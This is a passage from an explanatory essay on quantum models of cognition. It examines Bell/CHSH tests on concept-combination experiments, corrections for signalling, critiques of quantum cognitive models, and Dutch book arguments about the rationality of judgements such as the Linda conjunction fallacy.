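In every classical model of this kind, S lies between −2 and 2. To see why, write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that a person has a definite answer to each of the four questions: a, a′, b and b′. That person contributes

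ab + a′b + a′b′ − ab′ = b(a + a′) + b′(a′ − a).

If a and a′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Each person therefore contributes exactly 2 or −2, so the average over many people must lie between −2 and 2. The same limit holds when answers involve chance, because we can count the result of the chance event as part of the person's state. It also holds if the minus sign is moved to any other of the four terms.

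A quantum model can reach 2√2, or about 2.83, with an entangled state, here a superposition of "yes to both" and "no to both". Each question is a line in a plane, and the answers to two questions agree with probability cos² θ, where θ is the angle between their lines. If A is at 0°, B at 22.5°, A′ at 45° and B′ at 67.5°, the first three pairs in the sum are 22.5° apart, so each has E = 0.854 − 0.146 = 0.707. A and B′ are 67.5° apart and have E = −0.707. The sum subtracts this last term, so it equals 4 × 0.707 = 2.83, and no quantum model of two separate parts can exceed this.

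The test requires the share of people who say yes to A to be the same whether A is paired with B or B′. This is easy to achieve with distant particles but hard with people. If the share changes, information about one question is affecting the answer to the other, which physicists call signalling. No model with two separate parts, classical or quantum, can then fit the data.

Even a perfect Bell test would not exclude every classical model. Tull and Ozawa prove that any data without signalling still fit a classical model in which a person answers the two questions one after the other and remembers the first answer. A violation of a Bell inequality would rule out only classical models that keep the two parts separate, so its strength as evidence would depend on how good the reasons were for believing that the mind keeps them separate.

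### The Animal Acts

The Brussels group has claimed violations of this kind for combined concepts. In the best-known experiment, Aerts and Sozzo asked 81 people to pick the best example of "The Animal Acts" from four phrases, such as "the horse whinnies". There were four such sets, each combining one of two pairs of animals with one of two pairs of sounds. In the calculation of E, horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1 and the alternatives as −1.

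| Animals | Sounds | Choices | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | Horse growls 5%, horse whinnies 63%, bear growls 26%, bear whinnies 6% | −0.78 |
| Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | Horse snorts 59%, horse meows 2%, bear snorts 30%, bear meows 9% | 0.36 |
| Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | Tiger growls 78%, tiger whinnies 9%, cat growls 9%, cat whinnies 5% | 0.65 |
| Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | Tiger snorts 15%, tiger meows 9%, cat snorts 10%, cat meows 67% | 0.63 |

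With the minus sign on the first term, the sum is 2.42, which is above the classical limit of 2 and below the quantum limit of 2.83. Aerts and Sozzo concluded that the concepts "animal" and "acts" are entangled.

But the data fail the condition about signalling by a wide margin. When the sounds were growling and whinnying, 86% of people chose the tiger over the cat. When they were snorting and meowing, only 23% did. This happened because people know that cats meow, and they chose the animal and the sound together. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala raised this objection in 2014.

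Aerts and colleagues have replied that shifts like this do not prove that signalling takes place, and that physicists should take similar shifts in their own experiments more seriously. They model the choice of animal and sound as a single entangled measurement instead of two separate ones. This is a reasonable way to describe people choosing a whole phrase, but it means they can no longer rely on Bell's theorem. As Tull and Ozawa point out, a classical model that also treats the phrase as one choice can give each phrase its observed probability.

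### Correcting for signalling

Dzhafarov and Kujala also developed a test for data with signalling. If 86% of people choose the tiger in one situation and 23% in another, at least 63% would have to choose differently in the two situations, whatever the cause. The test checks whether the correlations require more changes than these shifts already do. For each of the four questions, the shift in the share of people who give a particular answer is doubled and subtracted from the CHSH sum. Dzhafarov and Kujala call the data contextual only if the result is above 2.

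Tull and Ozawa reprint data from two other experiments, which we can treat in the same way. In one, by Aerts and colleagues, people chose the best example of "two different wind directions" from pairs that combined, for instance, north or south with north-east or south-west. In the other, Peter Bruza and colleagues primed people with one sense of "ring" or "pen", asked them to interpret the phrase "ring pen", and recorded whether their interpretation followed the prime.

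| Experiment | CHSH sum | Correction for shifts | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Animal Acts | 2.42 | 3.78 | −1.36 |
| Two different wind directions | 2.48 | 0.68 | 1.80 |
| Ring pen | 2.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

The value exceeds 2 in all three experiments before the correction and in none afterwards. The experiment with wind directions comes closest to exceeding 2 after the correction, perhaps because people's knowledge of the compass gives them no reason to prefer a particular direction, whereas their knowledge of animals gives them strong reason to prefer particular sounds.

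### The Snow Queen

In 2018 Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov reported an experiment that did pass the corrected test. They used Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Each online participant chose one of two characters and one of two descriptions, and was told to make the choices match the story. The pair of characters was either Gerda and the troll or the Snow Queen and the old Finn woman. The pair of descriptions was either beautiful and unattractive or kind and evil.

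In the story, Gerda is beautiful and kind, and the troll is neither. The old Finn woman is kind but unattractive, and the Snow Queen is beautiful but evil. If we count Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" as +1, three of the four correlations should be positive and the one between the Snow Queen and "kind" should be negative, a pattern that makes the CHSH sum large.

People's choices shifted with the options on offer, so there was signalling here too. But the sum remained above 2 after the correction, and Cervantes and Dzhafarov concluded that the choices were contextual in a way that one question's direct influence on the other could not explain.

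The result correctly describes a mathematical property of the data, but it is not evidence for quantum probability. If everyone followed the instructions and each matching pair was chosen equally often, there would be no shifts and the CHSH sum would be 4. This is well above the quantum limit of 2.83, so a quantum model with separate parts would fail as badly as a classical one. Yet a participant only has to remember the story and pick one of the two pairs that match it, which a short computer program could do with a list of eight pairs and a coin flip.

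A more informative experiment would not tell people to match their answers. Tull and Ozawa tentatively suggest using the video described earlier, with questions about whether the sound was loud or far away and whether the picture was red or natural. The answers would favour quantum models only if they showed no signalling and gave a CHSH sum between 2 and 2.83. Tull and Ozawa warn that such data may be difficult or impossible to find because the parts of the mind are closely connected.

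## What would a successful quantum model say about the mind and about rationality?

A quantum model could predict people's judgements perfectly without explaining how people reach them or showing whether the judgements are sensible. Critics made both points in 2013, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published more than 30 short commentaries alongside Pothos and Busemeyer's article on quantum models.

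### Is there a process behind the projection?

Daniel Navarro and Ian Fuss asked what a quantum model is supposed to explain. It could set a standard for sound reasoning, but they saw no sign of that, because statisticians have good reason to use classical probability for everyday data. It could describe what neurons do, but the modellers say they are not claiming this. Navarro and Fuss thought the most promising reading was that it describes the mental steps that lead to an answer, but they found it hard to say what those steps are. For example, Pothos and Busemeyer's rule of thumb for spotting incompatible questions does not explain why some thoughts interfere with each other and others do not.

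Julian Marewski and Ulrich Hoffrage contrasted quantum models with simple decision rules, which specify what information people look up, in what order, and when they stop. Researchers can test such rules against reaction times and eye movements, even when two rules predict the same choices. Bradley Love, who had the same worry about classical Bayesian models, suggested treating a projection as a mental operation that takes time, has limited capacity and changes as children develop.

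Cleotilde Gonzalez and Christian Lebiere offered a rival account of Linda that does describe a mental process. In their computer model of memory, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" are separate items, and people tend to retrieve the one with more links to the description. In their illustration, "bank teller" has three links and "feminist bank teller" has seven. But if a combination collects the links of both its parts, "feminist bank teller" should come to mind at least as easily as "feminist" alone, and people usually rate it as much less likely than "feminist".

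Artem Kaznatcheev and Thomas Shultz found two gaps in the quantum account. First, the model of the conjunction fallacy needs the judge to start with the likelier statement, but no quantum measurement can reliably reveal which of two projections is longer before the judge makes either, so the modeller has to add this step from outside the theory. Second, in some models the state vector rotates while a person deliberates. If nothing outside disturbs it, the vector eventually returns almost exactly to its starting point, so a person who thought for long enough would return to their original state of mind. Physicists avoid this by letting the system interact with its surroundings. Kaznatcheev and Shultz recommended the same for psychology, but the enlarged theory includes classical Markov models as special cases, which makes it harder to test against them.

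Michael Lee and Wolf Vanpaemel made the most sweeping objection, that quantum theory treats the remaining uncertainty as basic and so leaves no further causes to look for. If asking about Clinton changes what people say about Gore, a classical modeller instead treats the earlier question as a further cause and tries to find out how it works. The objection is fair to one interpretation of quantum physics, but it does not carry over well to models that assume a classical brain. Someone who uses projections to predict order effects can still study what the Clinton question brings to mind.

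If people cannot consider incompatible questions together, they must consider them one after the other. Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), who are supporters of the model, suggest in *The rational status of quantum cognition* that this could be tested with methods that distinguish serial from parallel thinking, though they describe this as an aspiration. The results could count against the model, since people might turn out to consider feminism and bank telling at the same time.

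### Quantum statistics from ordinary neurons

Stuart Hameroff, who believes that structures inside neurons perform quantum computations, argued in 2013 that a mind that follows quantum mathematics probably runs on a quantum brain. The inference is weak because ordinary waves also interfere.

José Acacio de Barros and Patrick Suppes proposed in 2009 that wave-like electrical activity in neurons could produce interference. The two-dimensional model of Linda can illustrate how. In that model, the path to "bank teller" through "feminist" has length 0.600 and the path through "not feminist" has length 0.283. If two groups of neurons oscillate with these strengths, exactly out of step, their combined signal has strength 0.317. If the chance of an answer is the square of the signal's strength, "bank teller" has probability 0.10, which rises to 0.36 if the second group stops oscillating. These match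 the model's figures for "bank teller" and for "feminist and bank teller", although nothing in the example is quantum. The example does assume the squaring rule, however, and a full account would have to explain why neurons follow it.

Bruce MacLennan suggested a mechanism for how an answer changes the state. Having to give a definite answer could make groups of neurons compete, with the winning group strengthening the activity that matches its own pattern and suppressing the rest. To reproduce quantum probabilities, each group must win with a probability proportional to the squared overlap between its pattern and the current activity, which MacLennan again assumes.

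Projection is easy to compute. To project a vector with coordinates x and y onto a line in the direction (0.8, 0.6), a network computes two weighted sums, 0.64x + 0.48y and 0.48x + 0.36y. Simple models of neurons add up weighted inputs in this way.

In 2009, Peter beim Graben and Harald Atmanspacher proved that a classical system can have incompatible properties if observers cannot tell all of its states apart. Brain scans have this limit, since many patterns of activity give the same reading. Yes-or-no questions may have it too, because people can say yes in many different states of mind.

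All of this makes it plausible that a classical brain could produce quantum-like answers, but not that it does so in these ways when people think about Linda. Reinhard Blutner and beim Graben tried to explain why we should expect quantum rules at all. They imposed general conditions on any test that can change the state of the person tested. For example, testing a property that already holds must leave the state unchanged, and testing it twice must have the same effect as testing it once. With some more technical conditions, these lead to subspaces of a Hilbert space, and Gleason's theorem then gives the probabilities.

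The conclusion depends on whether people meet the conditions. The lamp in the previous section does not meet them, because answering question B switches it off even when the answer was certain to be "on". Experiments would have to show whether people answering questions behave more like projections or more like the lamp.

### A bet that Linda's judge must lose

*Perspectives on correctness in probabilistic inference from psychology* (Pothos, Basieva and colleagues, 2019) points out that psychologists ask what people should conclude, whereas nobody asks what an apple should do when it leaves the branch. A model may describe a judgement accurately without justifying it, just as a good theory of optical illusions does not make the illusions true. The 2019 paper accepts that a theory can also permit the conjunction fallacy without adequately explaining why people commit it.

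In 2013 Mike Oaksford asked for a simple reason to regard quantum probability as rational. Following logic keeps people from contradicting themselves, and following classical probability keeps them from accepting bets they are bound to lose. Oaksford was wrong to think that quantum logic allows contradictions, since no state vector lies on both the "happy" line and the "unhappy" line, but his point about betting needed an answer.

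Imagine a real woman who fits the description of Linda, and a judge who gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.10 and "feminist and bank teller" a probability of 0.36. A ticket on a statement pays $100 if the statement is true. The judge should think $10 a fair price for the first ticket and $36 a fair price for the second, whether buying or selling. A bookmaker sells the judge the conjunction ticket for $36 and buys the bank-teller ticket from the judge for $10. The judge is now $26 down, and the tickets pay out as follows:

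| The truth about Linda | Judge receives | Judge pays | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist and bank teller | $100 | $100 | −$26 |
| Bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $100 | −$126 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$26 |

The judge loses money no matter what Linda turns out to be. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. According to the Dutch book theorem, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, people whose prices follow classical probability are safe from Dutch books.

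### Can quantum probabilities escape the bookmaker?

Pothos and colleagues argue that quantum probabilities are just as safe if each bet specifies the order of the questions. Within a single order, they have every property the theorem requires. They are never negative, an answer that is certain has probability 1, and the probabilities of answers that exclude each other add up. The probability of the second answer given the first is the probability of the sequence divided by the probability of the first answer. A bookmaker who bets only on "feminist, then bank teller" therefore cannot guarantee a win.

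The sure loss arises when the bookmaker combines a bet on that sequence with a bet on "bank teller" alone. Pothos and colleagues reply that for incompatible questions these are different events. "Bank teller" may mean one thing alone and another in the context of feminism, so Linda could be a bank teller in the second sense but not in the first. In that case the judge collects $100 on the conjunction, pays nothing on the other ticket and ends up $74 ahead, so the loss is no longer certain.

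Electrons show how this can make sense. If an electron's spin points up, a vertical measurement will never find it down. But if a physicist measures the horizontal spin first, the sequence "left, then down" has a probability of one quarter. The horizontal measurement changes the electron, so bets on "down" and on "left, then down" depend on different experiments, and a bookmaker cannot settle both on one undisturbed electron.

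An employer's records show whether Linda is a bank teller, and she is either active in the feminist movement or not. Unlike measuring an electron's spin, looking up one of these facts does not change the other. The bookmaker can check them in either order, and the tickets pay the same whatever order the judge thought about them in. The psychologist Steven Sloman put this objection to Pothos and colleagues, who accept it. They say the mistake is to treat two questions as dependent on context when they are not. They say the same of people who think that a Scandinavian is more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair.

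A change in meaning could still explain the mistake. Pothos and colleagues tested this idea with 1,838 online participants. Some estimated how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and others did so on a screen that also asked about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The typical estimate was about 9 in the first group and 11 in the second (p = 0.043). For a similar story about Bill, the accountant who might play jazz, the estimates were about 5 and 7.

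These shifts are small, and the other questions on the screen could have raised the estimates without any change in meaning. The explanation also does not easily fit the original experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman's students saw both statements together. "Bank teller" therefore had the same context in each, yet most students chose the conjunction. A defender would have to say that they still judged "bank teller" as if it stood alone.

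### When is it rational to rate a conjunction higher?

Pothos and colleagues give examples where it makes sense to rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. In one, a baby called Eve sleeps on her front 90% of the time, and her parents bet on her position at ten and at eleven o'clock. If nobody disturbs her, she has a 10% chance of being on her back at eleven. But if her parents check at ten, she wakes and moves around. Suppose she is then equally likely to settle on her front or her back. The chance that they find her on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well above 0.10. No bookmaker can exploit this, because the two bets are about different nights, one with a check at ten and one without.

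In another example, a student who hears his parents ask whether "Bubbles" will have a heart attack thinks of his pet fish. If they ask whether Bubbles will go to the supermarket and have a heart attack, he realises that they mean his grandfather. He can reasonably give the longer statement a higher probability.

These judgements are rational, but classical probability can explain them if we distinguish an undisturbed baby from one who has just woken up, or a fish from a grandfather. Pothos and colleagues agree that a classical model can make such distinctions. They prefer the quantum model because it uses the angles between subspaces to specify how the two versions of a question are related. But what happens to Eve depends on how babies sleep, and it is not obvious why an angle should describe that better than an ordinary conditional probability.

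They also suggest that a quantum judgement can be rational if the person who settles the bet shares the judge's view of the context. In the Linda problem, that person would have to be willing to pay out on "feminist and bank teller" while denying that Linda is a bank teller.

### A shortcut for a limited mind

A more modest defence is that the judgement is wrong but the method behind it is reasonable. Treating questions as incompatible reduces the number of dimensions needed, and the saving grows quickly with the number of questions. A full classical model of twenty yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of more than a million combinations of answers. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer describe quantum probability as a more local version of classical probability, in which people reason classically within small groups of compatible questions and inconsistencies appear only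 between groups. The method would then lead to mistakes about Linda but save effort elsewhere.

Some evidence supports this. Pothos and colleagues cite work suggesting that people who do well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers are more likely to treat questions as compatible.

But a judge with limited memory can still be coherent. A judge who treated being a feminist and being a bank teller as independent would multiply 0.86 by 0.10 and give the conjunction a probability of 0.086. This takes only two numbers and leaves the bookmaker with no sure win. Pothos and Busemeyer rightly object that assuming independence also causes errors, since feminists may be more or less likely than other women to work in banks. To defend the quantum shortcut as rational, they would need to show that it leads to smaller losses than simple classical shortcuts do, over the range of questions people actually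 face.
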